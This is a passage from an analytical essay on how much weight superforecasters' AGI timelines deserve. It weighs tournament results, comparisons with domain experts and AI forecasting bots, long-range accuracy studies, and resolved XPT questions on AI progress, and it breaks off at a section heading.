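Their clarification argues indirectly that superforecasters would have won anyway. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and the formula's. The formula had beaten the analysts' market a year earlier, so if superforecasters were about as accurate as the formula, they probably would have beaten that market too. This seems plausible only as a guess, because it combines results from different years and treats the lack of a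 significant difference as equality.

Even a direct win over analysts in a market would not quite have been a win over experts. A commenter on the review, who had co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out that analysts specialise while the questions ranged widely, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble. Secrecy limits who can take part in a classified market, and markets with few traders work badly. The commenter also suspected that analysts give secret information too much weight simply because it is secret.

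The project's way of producing forecasts is still impressive, but the AGI dates in circulation are mostly plain medians of superforecasters' answers, not weighted by past accuracy or extremised. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say that algorithms generally don't improve superforecasters' accuracy by much. If so, using a plain median loses little, but the 34.7% figure still applies to forecasts that were combined differently.

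### Forecasters and domain experts

Most people deciding whether to trust superforecasters on AGI must choose between them and AI specialists, so how forecasters compare with experts matters more than how they compare with the public. Leech and Yagudin searched for every relevant study. They were 99% confident that forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and most had serious problems. For example, some experts had goals besides accuracy, and some groups of experts were too small to produce a good combined forecast. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

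The fairest test would compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, aggregating both groups' forecasts the same way. Leech and Yagudin knew of only one such comparison, an unpublished extension of a study of disease forecasts, in which the forecasters did about 3% better. If that is a difference in Brier scores, it is like scoring 0.194 instead of 0.200. An edge that small on a different subject is too little to justify choosing between the XPT groups' dates for the four-part AI checklist, which were 14 years apart.

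Leech and Yagudin also made two more speculative suggestions. They gave a 33% probability that the bar for top forecasters is low, so that an expert with basic training who is willing to forecast regularly could match the best. They gave a 40% probability that expertise helps enough in complex fields such as machine learning that it might be better to look for specialists who enjoy forecasting. Both probabilities are below even odds, so neither suggestion is a finding of the review.

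Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, objected that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters, and said that the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together. The objection is fair, but if hardly anyone has compared the two groups, there is also hardly any evidence that superforecasters are better. On this record, members of the public have good reason to prefer a superforecaster's view of next year's elections to their own, but very little reason to prefer a superforecaster to a specialist on the specialist's subject.

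### AI systems with similar scores

Since 2024, superforecasters have also been compared with AI systems. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that regularly tests AI systems on new questions about future events, so that no system can have learned the answers in training. Its "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and its "dataset questions" come from regularly updated statistics. A typical dataset question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date.

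Researchers gave 200 questions to superforecasters, members of the public and 17 language models in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the best model's forecasts (p < 0.001). The best models did about as well as the public. Some of these scores were provisional, because the researchers graded forecasts on unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast.

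The models then improved quickly. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, the median public forecast fell from second place on the benchmark to 22nd in the year to October 2025. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters still had a large lead on market questions in April 2026, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the nearest AI system. By July several systems had caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions.

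"Caught up" here means that the institute could not show a difference in accuracy. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would be common if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind the p-values were about 0.15, which is compatible with equal accuracy but also with a modest lead for the superforecasters. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

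The website Metaculus runs a more direct contest, between AI bots and ten "Pro" forecasters whom it selects for their records on the site and the clarity of their explanations. Both sides answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the Pro team gave. A score of −20 therefore means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series:

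| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

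The spring contest had 99 shared questions, and Metaculus gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the difference between the two sides, so either may actually have been slightly better. Individual Pros kept an advantage for longer than the Pro team did. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, but in summer only four did. Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition. On 20 August, with the summer season unfinished, they held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares results like these to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with one of the companies whose bots compete.

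Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, the company objects that ForecastBench compares the newest AI systems with superforecasters' answers from July 2024. The two sides answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although the tournament had shown how much teams help. They answered a great many questions in little time and hardly updated their answers. About eight of them answered each question, while the company normally uses at least 16.

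According to *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data from August 2026, the superforecasters' market score is based on 57 resolved questions, yet it counts as much as their score on 521 dataset questions. The institute converts Brier scores to a scale on which 50 is a coin flip and 100 is perfect foresight. On that scale, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April and 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. This drop is as large as their April lead over the nearest AI system.

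Good Judgment's other main complaint is that AI systems may just copy market prices. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market's forecasts, its own forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters held at 100% for a cut while the market was in the low 90s, and they were right. But being right at 100% instead of 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, so one meeting is weak evidence that superforecasters are better than the market.

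In July the company could still point out that the Pros had won every Metaculus contest "by a large margin", but the spring results, published in September, and the summer results, published in December, weakened that argument. These contests also avoid the problem of old human forecasts. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, though they had only three days for each question. The best AI systems now seem to roughly match excellent human forecasters on short questions, but apparently nobody has yet tested them against superforecasters working in their usual teams over several months.

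Near parity between AI systems and superforecasters is a problem for anyone who defers to superforecasters only because of their scores. If a good enough score on next quarter's events justifies deference on AGI, an AI system with the same score deserves the same deference. Few people seem willing to go that far. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking two AI forecasting systems how likely the US and China are to agree a treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose political allies were funding efforts to achieve such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what these systems are probably good at.

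That could be motivated reasoning, as Alexander half admits. But there is some evidence that AI systems' accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't carry over even to closely related ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Human superforecasters may not have the same weakness, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought they were still better than AI systems at conditional questions. But superforecasters would need some evidence besides their scores to show that their skill extends to other kinds of questions.

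The bots' success may also mean that a good part of a high tournament score comes from diligent work with past data. De Neufville used to think that AI systems lacked the judgement that forecasting needs, but now thinks judgement matters less than it seemed. People often rely on it because thorough research would take them a week, whereas an AI system can do the research in half an hour and base nearly every step on historical frequencies. Working with past data is a valuable skill, but there is little such data for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

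Agreement between superforecasters and AI systems on an AGI date would not count as two independent opinions, because AI systems learn from what people have written, including published forecasts. Some also copy any forecast they are shown.

### Limits of the tournament questions

The organisers of ACE avoided questions with near-certain answers, because a question that everyone gets right cannot separate good forecasters from bad ones. As a result, the tournament left very small probabilities largely untested. Some of the AGI forecasts that matter most are very small, such as the XPT superforecasters' 1% for 2030. Checking whether events that a forecaster gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time requires many such forecasts. Even if the true rate were 5%, there would be a 4% chance of seeing at most one event in a hundred independent questions. The tournament's first two years had only 199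 questions of any kind.

The questions also had to be settled soon. Going by LEAP's median date of 2047, the AGI question has a horizon about 75 times as long as the average question in the first two years of ACE. Apart from any general decline in accuracy over longer horizons, short questions made the scores look better because the project averaged each forecaster's score over the days a question was open, including the last few, when the answer was often nearly obvious. Superforecasters scored 0.07 in the last week and 0.25 in the first. An AGI forecast made today is much more like a first-week forecast, and the forecaster cannot make up for the lower accuracy by updating the forecast before anyone has to act on it.

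ForecastBench will eventually test longer-range forecasts, because its dataset questions have horizons of up to ten years. The superforecasters' three-year forecasts from 2024 come due in 2027, and their ten-year forecasts in 2034. But these questions cover topics like stock prices and protest counts, for which forecasters have extensive historical data.

Finally, tournaments need questions that everyone will read the same way. Anyone could check whether Berlusconi was still prime minister on 1 January 2012. Organisers have trouble even with questions like this. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot contest. An AGI forecast depends much more on interpretation. A panel resolves LEAP's version, so forecasters have to predict the panelists' standards as well as the technology.

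## Accuracy of forecasts made 5 to 25 years ahead

Superforecasters earned their scores on questions that mostly resolved within a year, while LEAP's median AGI date is about two decades away. If accuracy fades quickly with distance, those scores may have little bearing on AGI. The best-known evidence that it fades comes from Tetlock's earlier project for the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The project collected forecasts from some 280 anonymous experts, according to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*.

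### One to five years

The experts answered questions such as whether the majority party in a stable democracy would keep its majority through two more elections, and whether a country's economic growth would speed up over the next five years. Tetlock compared their forecasts for the next year or two with longer-range ones, usually for three to five years ahead. In the 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

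*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, re-examined Tetlock's original scores and found a small decline in experts' accuracy on longer-term forecasts. On Tetlock's scales, the experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points in the short term and 16 in the longer term. Their forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes in the short term and 13% in the longer term. For people forecasting outside their own field, that share fell only from 14% to 13%.

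The experts' poor accuracy at short range is more discouraging than its decline at longer range. Even over a year or two, they had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. But the book could not show that forecasting is hopeless beyond five years, because only a few ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their target dates.

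None of these experts were superforecasters. For superforecasters, the longest-range evidence from the Good Judgment Project is a chart in its unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA, which Muehlhauser reproduces. About 375 days before a question closed, regular volunteers were no better than chance at picking the more likely side. Superforecasters were much better than chance, and about as accurate as at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy at longer horizons. That may be so, but twenty years is a big extrapolation from one. Only questions open for more than a year could be scored at 375 days, and those may have been easier.

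### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a verified test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as Quebec leaving Canada or Russia and Ukraine changing their boundary. By 2022 the researchers could score some of the 25-year forecasts.

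The researchers classified people as specialists based on how they described their own careers. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 said they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or proliferation. In 1997 the standard was roughly having written about the subject, which gave 11 nuclear specialists and 9 border specialists. The non-specialists were highly educated professionals, so the study did not compare specialists with the general public.

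Forecasters chose from 11 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A forecaster who thought a country had a 3% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons had to answer 0%, and 65% of all answers were 0%. Forecasters could not give a probability like the XPT superforecasters' 1% for AGI by 2030.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first was to answer 0% every time. This rule receives a penalty of 1 for each event that happens and 0 otherwise, so its average Brier score is the share of cases in which something changed. The second was to answer with that share every time. This rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the figure. These scores use the ordinary Brier scale, on which always answering 50% scores 0.25.

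| Subject and horizon | Always answering 0% | Always answering the true base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
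| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, nuclear specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. The average gap per question was 0.40 times the standard deviation of the gaps (*d* = 0.40). On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

Nuclear specialists raised fewer false alarms than non-specialists, although the researchers had suspected that specialists might exaggerate the danger because alarm makes their field look important. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists. Countries that did go nuclear within 25 years had received an average probability of 72% from specialists and 52% from non-specialists. The specialists' worst error was on Iran, which they gave a 52% chance over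 25 years, slightly more than non-specialists did.

The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. The statistical test (p < 0.001) treats 126 combinations of country, year asked and horizon as separate observations, although Pakistan alone supplies six of them, so the real uncertainty is larger than the p-value suggests. The researchers also checked some alternative histories. If Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly, to *d* = 0.43. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then built one too, it would have been 0.36.

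Brier errors grew by 0.005 for each additional year ahead on border questions and by 0.002 on nuclear weapons questions. Some of this increase is unavoidable, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, and common events are harder to score well on than rare ones. Comparing forecasters' errors with those of the true base rate is a fairer way to measure lost skill. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five years but only about a tenth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, specialists' error was still about half the base rate's at 25 years.

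These results are real evidence of long-range skill, where previously there were only anecdotes. But Tetlock and colleagues warn against concluding much from them. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The researchers had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance. They concede that a critic could attribute the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

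They also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. On these curves, nuclear specialists would still beat a 50% guess when forecasting a century ahead, while forecasts about borders would stop doing so slightly more than 50 years ahead. This is an easy standard to meet, since the table shows that always answering 0% would have beaten the 50% guess at every horizon.

### Why knowledge helped on only one subject

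Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, attributes the difference to technical knowledge. Someone who follows Iran's nuclear programme in the newspapers will probably misread its progress, and non-specialists tend to overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. Border disputes are easier for an outsider to understand.

Daniel Treisman, another political scientist who commented on the study, thinks expertise helps most when the causes of an event are moderately regular. It helps less when they are so regular that everyone can predict the outcome, or so irregular that nobody can. Nuclear proliferation seems to fall in the middle range because a country needs certain materials and skills, and its leaders need a reason to use them. Borders can change in far more ways, and a specialist on one secessionist movement may know little about another.

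In their reply, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists' lead over non-specialists in forecasts about nuclear weapons grew with the horizon. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen case that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case that did not. Between five and 25 years ahead, this fell from 98% to 97% for specialists and from 93% to 89% for non-specialists. For forecasts about borders, it fell from about 86% to 75% for both groups.

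The best long-range result in the study belongs to specialists on a technical subject, which is a problem for anyone who would defer to superforecasters, who are generalists, over AI specialists. However, the non-specialists in the study were not superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues cite gains of 25% to 40% from selecting superforecasters, all on short-range questions. If those gains are reductions in the Brier score, and if they held for decades, they would lower the non-specialists' nuclear score from 0.057 to between 0.043 and 0.034, and the lower figure would match the specialists' score. But nobody has measured whether the gains last that long.

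AGI forecasters may also lack the regular patterns that helped the nuclear specialists. By 1997 several countries had built nuclear weapons, and the engineering was well understood. A specialist could judge a country's chances by asking whether it had a weapons programme, whether it felt threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions could stop it. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a checklist like this might turn non-specialists into "instant experts". Nobody has built AGI, so even AI specialists have no tested checklist. The study provides some reason to give specialists more weight on long-range technical questions, but the case is weaker for AGI than for nuclear weapons.

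The study also gives some support for using median AGI dates. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, where a plain average did slightly better than a formula designed to combine people's information. The formula did better at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people disagree at long range mostly because of random error, which averaging removes. However, superforecasters who read the same history of failed AI predictions could all be too cautious, and averaging would not remove that shared error.

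### How risk adds up

A long-range forecast also has to be consistent with shorter ones. If an event has the same probability *f* in each of *T* periods, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

If an event has probability *f* in each period, the chance that it doesn't happen in *T* periods is (1 − *f*)^*T*. With a 1% annual risk of nuclear war, the chance of a century without one is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one is 63.4%. Adding the annual risks would wrongly give 100%, and averaging them would wrongly give 1%.

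Tetlock and colleagues put each person's five-year forecast into the formula, which assumes constant risk, and compared the results with that person's 10- and 25-year forecasts. Someone who gave 20% for five years should have given 36% for 10 and 67% for 25. The typical forecast differed from the formula's result by 8 percentage points. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts too little, as if they were stuck on their first number. Nuclear specialists, who were the more accurate forecasters on this subject, also came closest to the formula.

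The formula is a useful check for AGI, but it assumes constant risk, which is probably wrong. In 2022 the XPT superforecasters' median forecast on the Bostrom question was 1% by 2030, about eight years ahead. The same annual rate would give only 3.5% by 2050 and 9% by 2100, but their medians for those years were 20.5% and 74.8%. These forecasts imply that the annual chance of AGI, if it has not already arrived, is about 0.1% until 2030, 1.1% from then until 2050, and 2.3% for the rest of the century.

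A rising annual chance makes sense for a technology that builds on earlier progress, so the superforecasters' answers don't have the kind of inconsistency that the formula can detect. But they do depend on the assumption that the annual chance will be around nine times higher after 2030 than before. No base rate could have supplied that number, and a good record on slow-moving variables is weak evidence that someone can estimate it.

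### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The 1997 group also gave probabilities for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

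AGI forecasts have the same problem because, until AGI arrives, whoever gave it the lowest probability for each passing year will have the best score, even if the true chance was much higher. A superforecaster who gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 would look very accurate in 2029, but one breakthrough could reverse that.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which penalises forecasters by −ln(*f*) when an event they gave probability *f* happens. The penalty would be 4.6 for a forecast of 1% and 3.0 for a forecast of 5%. The Brier penalties are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.90. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a catastrophe, although it doesn't measure how likely the catastrophe was.

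The two groups gave nearly the same forecasts for 50 years ahead (29% and 30%) and 100 years ahead (40% and 42%). Their accuracy over the first 25 years would therefore be little help in choosing between their longer-range forecasts, which is how the researchers had hoped to use it.

### Why older forecasts are little help

Muehlhauser tried to assess long-range forecasting by checking old forecasts instead of waiting for new ones to come due, and concluded that it was hard to learn much. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that automation would have produced "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Other forecasts were precise, but reliable data for checking them no longer existed.

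Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, because being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% confidence and bad for someone who claimed 90%. There was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with. Often nobody planned to check the results either, so the forecasters had little incentive to be accurate.

Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of more than 400 old forecasts, but scoring them fairly was difficult. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which seems close, but the study marked the forecast wrong. It treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

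AGI forecasts with probabilities and a named judge, such as those on the Bostrom question, avoid some of these problems. Muehlhauser points out that a judge can make almost any vague forecast scorable.

Long-range forecasts also depend on conditions that people often leave out. Poast cites the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to large-scale war. The great powers of western and central Europe stayed at peace, but he had specified in a footnote that his prediction assumed the end of NATO, which expanded instead. Sentinel's date for superhuman AI similarly assumed no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. If governments did slow AI down, a late arrival would be little evidence of whether Sentinel had judged the technology correctly.

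### Accuracy curves from forecasting websites

Public forecasting sites have far more data than the 1988 and 1997 questionnaires, though little of it covers long horizons. Among 47,548 forecasts on PredictionBook, where hobbyists record predictions and judge the outcomes themselves, those made less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, while the 1,369 made more than five years ahead averaged 0.140 (lower is better). On Metaculus, the combined forecasts scored slightly worse at longer horizons, at about 0.17 compared with 0.151 within a year.

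In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav found that forecasts of a given question on PredictionBook and Metaculus became more accurate as its resolution approached. But when different questions were compared, long-range ones did not have worse scores than short-range ones on PredictionBook, and the comparison was unclear on Metaculus. The PredictionBook result is probably due to people asking easier questions about the distant future, not to better foresight. If a border has a 5% chance of changing in ten years and forecasters say 5%, their expected Brier score is about 0.05. If they say 50% for a close election next month, they will get a worse score of 0.25.

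A curve of accuracy against horizon therefore depends heavily on which questions were chosen. Accuracy would stay nearly perfect at every horizon for questions about whether the sun will still exist, and would stay at chance for questions about coin tosses. The same objection applies to the superforecasters' chart and to the slow decline in accuracy on nuclear weapons questions. We could place AGI on such a curve only if we already knew how predictable AGI is.

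PredictionBook users also expected too much to happen. For forecasts more than five years ahead, a simple correction fitted to their record lowered 60% to about 41%. The correction is rough, but practised users made the same kind of mistake as beginners on forecasts more than a year ahead. If AGI were a typical PredictionBook question, this would be a reason to expect it later than people say. Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress is a reason to expect it sooner, and is more relevant because it concerns AI.

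Metaculus has more careful questions but very little long-range data. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* found only eight questions on the site whose forecasts could, at the time, be scored as of five years before they resolved. A Metaculus tournament asked for forecasts 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead, counting from 2022. Drawing on its early results, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long Term Forecasting* compares the long-range answers to opinion polls and argues that too many conditions could change along the way for them to work as predictions.

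### Predicting the long-run results of experiments

The most direct comparison of experienced forecasters and academics on long-run questions concerns randomised trials. David Rhys Bernard asked for funding in Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* so that superforecasters could answer surveys that academics had already received. The full study collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people on the effects of seven trials that had followed participants for at least five years. The long horizon was the time between a treatment and its measured effect, so the forecasters were not necessarily predicting years ahead.

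Experienced forecasters did better than academics on the main measure of accuracy, partly because they were better calibrated. This is the opposite of the nuclear result, and it supports the idea that some forecasting skill carries over to unfamiliar, slow-developing subjects. But neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Unlike the short course in IARPA's tournament, advice on good forecasting practice did not measurably improve the accuracy of the randomly chosen participants who received it.

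In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy had to choose between superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next century. He called the evidence on long-run accuracy scant but consistent with preferring superforecasters, who had been better than academics at estimating the range in which a development programme's effects would fall several years later. Clancy admits that predicting those effects is very different from predicting a biological catastrophe. It is also very different from predicting when AGI will arrive.

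More recent work has not filled this gap in the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls weighting long-range forecasts by track record an open problem, and recommends tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT partly to look for a link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts, but some of its questions will not resolve until 2030. Tetlock and colleagues have discussed repeating the 25-year study from 2024 to 2049, but the full results would arrive two years after LEAP's median date for AGI.

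## How superforecasters did on AI questions that have been settled

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival yet, but superforecasters have also answered smaller questions about AI, such as how well a system would do on a maths test by a given year. Some of these questions have now resolved, and the resolved ones are the closest thing we have to a direct test of whether forecasting skill transfers to AI. Most of them come from the XPT, whose participants finished forecasting in October 2022, and from LEAP, whose panelists began in 2025.

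### The XPT's resolved questions

The XPT had 169 participants. In a 2023 forum post, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its original report reverses the numbers and is probably right. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The institute then merged the groups so that the two sides could argue before everyone submitted individual forecasts again. It offered rewards both for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

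*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. That was disappointing for a persuasion tournament, but it makes scoring easier because the two groups' final forecasts were still different enough to compare.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They concerned biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that actually happened:

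| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

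Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more on all four questions. They should have anticipated this risk, because other forecasters had already made the same mistake. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's test scores through the platform Hypermind. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by mid-2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. One XPT participant cited this miss as a warning "to not underestimate future progress".

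Some of the superforecasters' errors seem to have come from not following the news. The record score on the MATH benchmark jumped from 7% to about 50% in July 2022, when Google announced its system Minerva. In first-stage forecasts made around that time, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, though they raised their forecasts in later stages (Steinhardt 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). Steinhardt notes that they may have run out of time in the first stage, and that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva.

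### Equal accuracy overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts. The most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. This is a good result for the superforecasters, since the experts were answering questions in their own fields. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

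The superforecasters presumably made up for their AI forecasts by doing better on other topics. One was climate technology, where they were too optimistic, but less so than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

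This makes the AI results harder to interpret. Someone who doubts every new technology will forecast hydrogen well and AI badly without knowing much about either. Experts who expect fast progress in their own field will likewise seem well informed if that field happens to speed up. With only two technologies to compare, we can't tell how much of the AI experts' advantage came from knowledge and how much from enthusiasm.

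Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the recent trend. The median of all participants' forecasts did about one standard deviation better than individuals, which was weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions can show that superforecasters are sensible about ordinary change, but they are a poor test of whether superforecasters would predict a sharp break.

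### How much the four AI results should count

Suppose a reader is unsure whether to use the superforecasters' probabilities for AI or the experts'. Each resolved question should shift the reader's odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened. On MMLU, for example, 25% against 7.2% shifts the odds towards the experts by 3.5 to 1. If the four results were independent, the reader could multiply the ratios:

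2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

A ratio of 65 to 1 would bring the reader's estimate close to the specialists'. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the superforecasters gave AGI by some year a 10% chance and the specialists gave it 40%. The reader began with odds of two to one in the superforecasters' favour, which made the combined estimate 20%. Shifting those odds by 65 to 1 towards the specialists would raise it to 39%.

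But multiplying the ratios assumes that someone who learned AI's score on MATH would have learned nothing about its likely score on MMLU. Superforecasters who believed that would have put the chance of all four results at about 1 in 32,000, and it's hard to imagine that many of them did. The results had a common cause, which was that general-purpose language models improved faster than people expected. According to Steinhardt, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the MMLU record in mid-2023, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training held the MATH record. Anyone who underestimated GPT-4 in 2022 was going to be wrong about both tests.

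At the other extreme, we could assume that AI could not have won Olympiad gold without also getting the three high test scores. The chance of all four results is then the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, a ratio of 3.7. Another rough method is to compare the averages across the four questions, 9.7% and 24.6%, which gives a ratio of 2.5. Counted as one event, the results therefore favour the experts by a factor of perhaps 2.5 to 4. The reader's estimate would rise from 20% to somewhere between 27% and 30%.

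The four results are probably much closer to one independent surprise than to four. The Olympiad medal may deserve some extra weight because it came two years after GPT-4 and required full proofs instead of short answers. But even if it was completely independent of the other three results, the ratio would be only about 9 to 1. The four results may also exaggerate the gap between the groups, because the institute highlighted them as surprises and the resolved questions included other measures of AI progress.

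When the Bostrom question reaches its first date in 2030, a yes will be much stronger evidence than a no. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%. By the same arithmetic, a yes would shift the odds towards the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would shift them towards the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### LEAP's panel and its early forecasts

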